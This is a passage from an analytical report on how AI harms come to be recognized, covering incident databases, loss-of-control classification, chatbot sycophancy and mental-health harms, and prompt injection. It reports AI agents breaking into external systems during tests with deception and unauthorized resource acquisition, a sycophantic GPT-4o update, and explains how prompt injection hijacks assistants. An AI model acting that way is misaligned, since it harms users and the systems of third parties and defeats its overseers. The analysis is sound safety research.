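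The known harm in 2026 included stolen credentials, copied user data and at least one deleted account. Nothing suggests losses near $1.4 billion, so these events count as deviations, the lowest of the three degrees of loss of control. Deviations are therefore a present risk, while the two higher degrees remain speculative. The cause doesn't affect this classification, because Stix and colleagues accept malfunctions without misalignment as possible triggers. Google's incidents would count as deviations even if "mistaken identity" fully explained them.

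Measuring severity in money makes the score depend partly on luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies checking it for malware. If ordinary developers had installed it, the same behavior could have cost far more. The scale is also logarithmic, so very different costs can have fairly close scores. An incident costing $1 million would score 41 out of 100, while the $1.4 billion threshold, which is 1,400 times as high, scores 62.

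The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, bases its warning levels on behavior. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* set them out in February 2026, before any of these events became public, so hindsight did not shape them. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in live systems, and Level 3 requires several such incidents that show a consistent pattern. In August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2, on the grounds that the models had gone beyond their tests and acted on real systems.

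Someone who put more weight on where the runs began could argue for Level 1. Someone could also argue for a higher level, because IST found three warning signs in AISI's most serious case: unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Three signs in a single case is one of IST's marks of Level 4, but so are widespread production incidents, and IST's summary does not specify whether a case must show every mark. Meta's and Google's incidents, which IST did not assess, would strengthen the argument for Level 3. But they came from the same fault at Irregular as Anthropic's, so incidents at five organizations are weaker evidence of a pattern here than they would be if each organization's had a separate cause.

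## What incident databases can and cannot show

Telling whether several incidents form a pattern requires a record that covers more than one company. Public databases have collected AI incidents since 2020, mostly from news reports. One well-documented entry is enough to show that a risk is present, but finding none does not show that the risk is still speculative, because many real events never reach a database. Yearly totals are also poor evidence of how fast a danger is growing.

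### How three collections work

Sean McGregor, an AI research engineer, started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 so that companies could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles. Editors decide whether each report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI, and group reports of the same event into one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a prolific contributor who stopped looking for articles about an event when further articles added nothing new, or when time ran out.

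Editors cannot always tell where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors made one entry for the whole scandal rather than one for each family, so it counts the same in the database's total as a single offensive chatbot reply.

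The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from each article. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one, so an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them. By mid-2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

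MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, but adds no events of its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the software still makes mistakes, but it stores a short justification for each decision so that people can investigate them. About half of the incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. No more than a few percent of incidents in any year happened before deployment, probably because journalists seldom hear about failures in a developer's own tests, such as the 2026 break-ins, unless the developer discloses them.

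### Two entries for one break-in

The OECD's monitor has two entries for the break-in by Meta's model Muse Spark, which Meta disclosed in August 2026. Both label it an incident, but for different reasons. The AI-generated explanation in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* is that the model altered another company's internal systems, which counts as harm to property. According to the other entry's summary, no damage occurred and the harm is reputational. That would make the event a hazard by the OECD's definitions, but the entry still has the incident label, with the explanation that the attack itself is "a realized harm scenario."

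If Muse Spark did change the other company's systems, the first explanation is reasonable. The facts given in the second do not support the same label. A reader checking whether this kind of break-in had already caused harm would get a different answer from each entry.

The duplication may have occurred because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The model that merges similar entries could also have failed to merge these two. Either way, a count of entries includes Meta's break-in twice.

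Duplicates and general articles can exaggerate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### How long an event takes to appear

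The delay between an incident and the first reports of it varies widely by type. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured this delay for two types in the AI Incident Database. The average was 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices), the median since 2021 was one day.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise an average. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. That is still much longer than the delay for deepfakes, which are often public from the moment someone posts them.

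Both figures cover only events that someone eventually reported. The databases add a further delay, because human editors work slowly and the OECD's software processes news that is one to four days old. But this delay is short compared with the time an event can remain secret.

### Where events drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database.

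| Stage | What has to happen | Example of a failure or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the event | Anthropic's earliest known break-in, in January 2026, went unnoticed until August |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI was involved | A credit-scoring model penalizes people from certain postcodes, who see only that the lender refused them |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | Students at a New Jersey high school reported AI-made fake nude images of classmates in private chats, but police recovered none |
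| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Irregular told Google about its break-ins in late July 2026, but the public did not hear of them until September |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Companies reported up to 22 self-driving collisions a month to California, but the AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | AISI found no harm from its agents' unauthorized actions in July 2026, so by the OECD's definitions they do not count as an incident |

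Mengesha and colleagues' credit-scoring model is hypothetical, because a harm that nobody traces to AI leaves no case to cite. Several of the real events eventually became public. The police had no images in the New Jersey case, but it has an entry in the AI Incident Database because parents organized and journalists covered their campaign. Harm to victims without that support might never have been recorded.

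Losses compound across the stages. Suppose 90% of dramatic events and 60% of slow, diffuse ones pass each of the six stages. About 53% of the dramatic events would reach the database (0.9⁶), but only about 5% of the slow ones (0.6⁶). If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about eleven dramatic events for every slow one.

These percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is well supported. A fatal crash of a self-driving car has a time, a place, a victim and usually an official investigation. The credit-scoring model does a little harm to each of many people, perhaps none of whom can afford a lawsuit, and the lender may replace it before anyone identifies the pattern. Incident databases also overrepresent English-language news and well-known companies.

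Slow harms, such as harm to workers, can be hard to find even when they are in a database. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both collections for harm to workers. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford had to guess keywords. These brought up 126 of its 721 incidents, of which 57 concerned harm to workers. The OECD's monitor had such a filter and listed 600 incidents in the United States over 19 months, but it marked 35% of them as future threats. Whether an event appeared as a labor problem depended largely on how journalists had framed it.

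### Why a rising count does not show rising danger

The most widely quoted totals come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reported 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, all from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) treats the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

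That may be true, but these totals cannot show it. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The number of incidents in a database can rise because people use AI systems more, because each use becomes more dangerous, or because a larger share of incidents is recorded. Suppose people use a type of AI system 10 million times in one year and 30 million times in the next, while recorded incidents double from 100 to 200. Each use could have become more or less dangerous, depending on how many incidents went unrecorded in each year.

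| Share of incidents recorded | Actual incidents | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 500, then 1,000 | 50, then 33 |
| Rises from 20% to 40% | 500, then 500 | 50, then 17 |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 500, then 2,000 | 50, then 67 |

If the share stays the same, twice as many incidents occur, but each use is a third less dangerous. A user choosing a product needs to know the rate per use, while a hospital that treats the victims needs to know the total.

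Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations that were harmful therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while their number grew by two thirds.

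These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published data on its own users and models to every chatbot, including companion apps that behave quite differently. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

The totals also depend on who is counting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a six-month average of 326 incidents a month in the OECD's monitor, roughly ten times the rate in the AI Incident Database. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabeling older entries, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect the change in method. In the AI Incident Database, the totals for past years keep changing as editors add events. The OECD's own *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more careful and analyzes changes in the share of media coverage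 that each of 14 themes receives.

In surveys by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. But among the organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The steady 8% is therefore compatible with a rise in incidents, which may have been concentrated in organizations that already had problems.

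### The public-health approach

Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act before they had accurate case counts, so they sorted the situation into broad phases. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
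3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents continue at a steady, high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: they continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work, and incidents are few and mild.

A speculative risk belongs in the first phase and a present risk in one of the others. Abraham and colleagues stress that the first phase means only that there is no evidence of harm, since harm may have occurred undetected.

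To assign a phase, they first use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent events have not yet been reported. They then divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Where news coverage could distort the figures, they also remove changes that follow public interest, as measured by Google searches. Finally, they use statistical software to look for lasting shifts in the result and apply fixed rules to its level and trend to assign each month a phase.

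They tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision in autonomous testing. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. Its monthly counts were almost unrelated to California's, with a correlation of 0.12. The phases from the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

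Part of the problem is that the first phase, "no evidenced occurrence", includes any month without a recorded incident, which was 57% of the months. A risk that had already killed people could therefore return to the first phase because journalists had nothing new to report, even though a risk is no longer speculative once a first instance is known.

The number of California incidents stayed flat between 2020 and 2024, but Abraham and colleagues found that the rate per mile driven seemed to fall. This fits their view that greater use accounts for many incidents. However, the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it does not show that the cars became safer.

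Their second case was deepfakes, with 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. In the adjusted data, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

This suggests that adjusted data could reveal a change before the totals do, though Abraham and colleagues identified the date only in hindsight, using years of later data. A software project's popularity is also a weak measure of how much it is used. Abraham and colleagues' rules would have put deepfakes in the fifth phase, "endemic and mitigated". They used their own judgment, perhaps rightly, to choose the fourth instead, because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

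Abraham and colleagues accept this and recommend that panels of experts assign the phases, using the statistics as one source of evidence. They show how an expert could identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 from the self-driving reports. This demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, because they already knew the industry's history and had the official collision data. They also concede that the method detected changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

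McGregor co-wrote the paper and has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of his own database, which makes the poor result for self-driving cars more convincing.

### What follows a report

Richards and colleagues studied what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer responds. The editors hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong so that others could avoid the same mistake.

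Only 48 incidents had a tagged response. Of the 163 tagged reports, five were official statements a company had made on its own initiative, and none appeared to have come to the database directly from a developer or deployer. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a robot that hit a toddler. None of the five gave enough technical detail for another company to learn from. Most of the other tagged reports contained comments companies had made to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers.

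Incidents were no more likely to get a response when the developer or deployer was known. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with a response. Most of that 29% were deepfakes, and the tagged reports described demands for new laws.

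Who is harmed may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organization. These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways.

The study measures public responses, so a company that fixed a fault quietly would look the same as one that did nothing, though a quiet fix does not help anyone else. Aviation's system works because professional investigators can examine the wreckage and the records, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors usually have only what journalists could find.

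### The founder's account

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments were supposed to share their own incidents, but that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He thinks the main obstacle for companies is legal. To prevent a repeat, an engineer needs a detailed record of how a product harmed someone, but a plaintiff's lawyer would look for the same record. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

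Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident databases without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could help a company recognize a risk in its own products, but it would not inform other companies or the public.

He thinks powerful companies will resist any data collection that exposes them to lawsuits, which creates a political problem for governments. He suggests starting with security incidents, since governments already share information about software vulnerabilities. The 2026 break-ins would count as security incidents, but the credit-scoring model would not.

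### Whether a database has led anyone to recognize a risk

McGregor lists research, international standards and news coverage among the database's achievements, and writes that it has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems. He does not name an organization that recognized a risk because of an entry, and Richards and colleagues do not describe one. Unpublished cases may exist, since a product team could read an entry and change its plans without telling anybody.

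Incident databases have their clearest documented influence on the press. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post with the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline called the informal post a study. The article may have made more people aware of the danger, but victims, banks and police had been dealing with deepfake fraud for years.

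In July 2026, another company's failure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is close to what McGregor had planned. But Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's own announcement, and it acted so quickly that the OECD's software might not have processed the news yet. The databases recorded a risk that had been recognized without them. This is the usual order, because they draw mainly on public reports, and somebody must notice an event and make it public before an editor or a language model can add it.

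## How harms from products in use came to be acknowledged

A break-in during a test leaves a transcript that someone can search later. Developers may also keep the conversations people have with chatbots at home, but they seldom learn what happened to those people afterwards. Ordinary products of this kind exposed the public to two dangers that specialists had described by 2023. One is that chatbots can reinforce delusions or fail people in a crisis, and the other is prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text and treats it as instructions. OpenAI made psychosis and mania part of its standard safety tests in October 2025, but nobody has clearly tied a very large loss to prompt injection.

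### A warning in 2023

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard tried ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes his "gut feeling" that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence). He proposed this as a hypothesis in an August 2023 editorial. His second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), was subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". The same year, Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that a warning that once sounded speculative looked "uncomfortably prescient".

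Nobody can date the first harm from a product in use, and some harm may have come before the warning. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the conversations for his death. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their child's death. Relatives brought all three cases to light only after the deaths.

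These deaths involved suicide, which OpenAI already treated as a safety matter. OpenAI took longer to treat delusions as one. A company can test whether its model gives a suicidal person a crisis line number and still miss that the model agrees, over many weeks, with someone's belief that he is under surveillance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first acknowledged a problem of this kind after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health.

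OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

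Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Training on users' approval had helped teach the model to flatter them, and the test also measured their approval, so a flattering model was likely to pass. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on whether people enjoyed the answers. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

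In OpenAI's defense, the testers' concerns were vague and mostly about tone and style, and the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Few updates would be released if every such doubt could stop one. But staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, though staff could have written one and delayed the update while they ran it.

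OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. It had started the release on Thursday, 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter.

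That lag of about three days applies only to the update. A sudden change is easy to notice because people remember how the product behaved the week before. If a model had been somewhat too agreeable since its launch, people would have had no earlier behavior to compare it with. The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and plaintiffs later blamed GPT-4o's original release for deaths and delusions.

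Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often such conversations occur, as percentages of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* notes that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month.

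| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the largest group includes everyone in the others, and 2.96 million, if nobody is in more than one group.

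Windows Central describes the 560,000 as people who turn to the chatbot for mental health help. OpenAI's estimate is broader and would include someone in a manic state who asks for help with a business plan and does not think anything is wrong.

None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Some people develop psychosis or plan suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. To find the effect of the product, researchers would need a comparison:

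excess risk = rate among users − rate among similar people who do not use it

If 7 in 10,000 users had a psychotic or manic episode in a given week, and similar nonusers had the same rate, there would be no excess among users. If the rate among nonusers were 5 in 10,000, the excess would be 2 in 10,000, or 160,000 of 800 million users. OpenAI's 0.07% is compatible with either result. Even finding no excess would not prove the product harmless, because a chatbot could persuade some people to see a doctor while making others worse.

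The comparison also requires measuring both groups the same way. OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs, and nonusers have no such conversations, so researchers would have to use something like medical diagnoses instead.

Detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 2 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software flagged all of them plus another 5 in 10,000 by mistake, the estimate would be 0.07%, and five of every seven flags would be wrong. The software can also miss people, so the true number could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

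The estimates also do not show how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reports that its latest update reduced undesirable answers by 65% to 80% across the three areas, but does not give the number before or after. On its hardest test conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. That gain probably overstates the improvement because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly.

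Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings, which suggests that the right answer is disputed in many cases.

The estimates measure exposure, the number of people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous. Only OpenAI could have produced them, because nobody else could search the conversations. The company acted on the estimates without settling the question of cause. About 26 months after Østergaard's first editorial, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before each release.

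### What psychiatrists have found

Psychiatrists, by contrast, see patients who are ill but not the many people who use chatbots without trouble.

The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports on a study in which psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the health records of about 54,000 Danish patients for clinical notes that mentioned "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most commonly delusions that grew worse or became more fixed.

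This is about one patient in 1,400, or 0.07%. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is the same, but only by coincidence, since OpenAI counted a share of all its users and the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients. The true number of Danish cases may be higher, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would not have mentioned them in their notes. Such notes can show that clinicians suspected chatbots of reinforcing patients' delusions, but with no comparison group, they cannot show how the same patients would have fared without chatbots. The Medical Republic nonetheless presents the study as showing that chatbots reinforced the delusions.

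In one reported case, doctors treated a man for mania and delusions that they linked to a chatbot. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full time. His recovery is consistent with the conversations having made him ill, but episodes of mania also end for other reasons.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but added that his opinion was uninteresting and that researchers had to test the hypothesis. Hudon and Stip (2025) use the popular term "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label, not as a new diagnosis. They ask how a chatbot might change the circumstances in which psychosis develops, which would make the chatbot one influence among several.

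The evidence is good enough to treat the danger as present, because documented patients got worse while a chatbot agreed with them. It does not yet support an estimate of how many people would have stayed well if they had not used a chatbot.

### The lawsuits

Ten days after OpenAI published its estimates, two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against it in California. One of them, Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), announced that the claims included wrongful death and assisted suicide, and accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to release without adequate testing. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to the major AI companies demanding stronger safeguards. The letter followed a Connecticut lawsuit that blamed a murder-suicide on delusions allegedly caused by AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

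More private suits followed. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes one from March 2026, in which a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman claimed that long use of ChatGPT had given her severe delusions, and that its developers had known of such harms and could have prevented them.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of states (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

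On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) summarizes Iowa's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona's complaint alleges that the chatbot also sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

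*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. The cases against OpenAI may therefore depend on whether it told the truth about ChatGPT. A state could win without proving how many people the chatbot had made ill, and a verdict would not settle that question.

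These suits could still help to date the delay, because a court deciding whether OpenAI misled people has to establish what its staff knew and when. Florida's allegations about internal warnings are so far unproven, but if they are true, OpenAI detected the harms earlier than anything it has published suggests.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits and parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for things like learning and productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure is an answer to the complaints, which concern a small number of people in trouble. Some of them may use the chatbot for hours, which an average would not show.

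In court the company will probably also argue that the users were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. The point about earlier crises is reasonable, and OpenAI's estimates cannot disprove it. But it is a weaker defense for a company that knows people in crisis use its product every week, because that knowledge gives it more reason to be careful about what the product tells them.

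### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from the rest. An assistant summarizing a supplier's document may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction from its user. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write a summary, the summary will be wrong, but if it can also send email or make payments, the company may lose data or money.

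Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and researchers have since demonstrated it in one product after another. Companies nevertheless kept giving AI assistants access to more of their systems. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger explains this using Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance. He applies it to a gradual over-reliance on what language models produce, especially when they act as agents. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or stop having a person check the output. They come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

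Willison (2025) linked to the essay that December and wrote that he had been worrying about the same thing for quite a while. Without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm, he asked, "is anyone going to care?"

Rehberger's point about past success is even stronger for attacks than for accidents. A run of safe shuttle flights was at least some evidence about the next flight, because nobody timed the cold weather to cause an accident. Attackers choose when to act. They may leave a product alone while it handles only restaurant bookings and attack it once it handles bank transfers, so a year without an attack on the bookings provides almost no information about the risk to the transfers.

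Rehberger's comparison with NASA fits less well in another respect. Vaughan described engineers who came to believe that the damage they saw was acceptable. A company that knows about prompt injection and ships its product anyway may have decided, without deceiving itself, that the benefits are worth the risk. Such a company would keep the same limits on its assistant until it had new evidence, such as a better defense. If a company instead lifts them only because nothing has gone wrong, Rehberger's diagnosis is correct.

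### Whether the Binance theft was such a case

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of the company's AI tools played a part in the attack. Four days later the lawyer 이광욱 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, discussed the theft alongside prompt injection in a Korean newspaper column. He noted that nobody had confirmed any use of AI, but he thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools.

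Binance published its own report on 3 November. Constantin (2026) describes the attack in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June the attackers infected the computer of an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset his credentials. In September the attackers used a fake job interview to infect another engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' machines, and nine days later they took the money.

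Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance's list of the attackers' methods, which includes "compromised internal AI tooling". That could mean prompt injection, among other things, and Binance's account neither mentions it nor rules it out. But the attackers already controlled an employee's computer. They may have been able to instruct the tool as him, with whatever access he had, and would then not have needed prompt injection.

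The theft shows that an AI tool with wide access can help an intruder move from one computer to the next, but based on what Binance has disclosed, it is not the case Willison was waiting for. Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the intruders' use of the victim's own AI, and that every other step was classic hacking that needed no AI model.

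The $6.3 billion also can't all be attributed to the tool, because the attackers had spent months collecting credentials and information about staff and might have reached the two developers some other way. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards. Limiting what an assistant can access helps whether an intruder tricks it or gives it instructions through a stolen account, so other companies could learn from the theft without knowing which had happened.

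In June, Binance fixed the part that had visibly failed, as OpenAI did when it repaired its internal service in July. By the time Binance replaced the first engineer's computer, the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with.

Segal said an employee might also keep quiet about a suspected fake job interview because reporting it means admitting to his employer that he was looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. He advises companies to promise not to punish anyone for such a report, which is close to what the officers of the Carl Vinson did for the seaman who lost his tool.

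### What ended each delay

| Event or hazard | What led to acknowledgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' feedback and OpenAI's own data | About 3 days from the start of the release |
| Chatbots and delusions | Press reports, families, lawsuits and OpenAI's measurements, in some combination | About 26 months from Østergaard's warning to routine tests |
| Binance's AI tool | A theft | 14 days from the misuse of the tool, 5 from the theft |
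| Prompt injection as a cause of large losses | Nothing so far | More than four years since Willison named it |

Not all of these times are measured from a first instance, so they are not recognition lags in the strict sense. For delusions and prompt injection, the first instance is unknown and only the date of the warning is known.

The fastest public account of a serious harm came after a financial loss. An exchange notices when billions of dollars leave its wallets, and its customers expect an explanation. Binance apologized to customers and promised to cover their losses. A user's worsening delusion does not appear in any company's financial records, and incident databases also tend to omit diffuse harms of this kind.

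The courts' influence is harder to judge. The parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, two months before it published its estimates, and the company may have acted partly because of the suit. But it had already acknowledged a concern about mental health in May, after the GPT-4o update, and it introduced its product for teenagers before any court had ruled on the states' claims. Lawsuits may have sped up the company's work on safeguards, but the order of events does not prove it.

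OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. It could see conversations, ratings and A/B test results, but it would not know about a hospital admission or a death unless someone told it. Families and doctors saw these events but did not know how common they were. To measure the excess risk, researchers would have to link people's private conversations to their medical histories.

With prompt injection, the developer and the deployer are often different companies. A developer can test how often its model obeys instructions hidden in a document, but its customers decide which accounts and systems the model can reach, and they have the records of what it did there. At Binance, the requests to the AI tool came through an employee's own computer, so even a developer watching for misuse might have mistaken them for an engineer's normal work.

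## Declaring a danger before anyone is harmed

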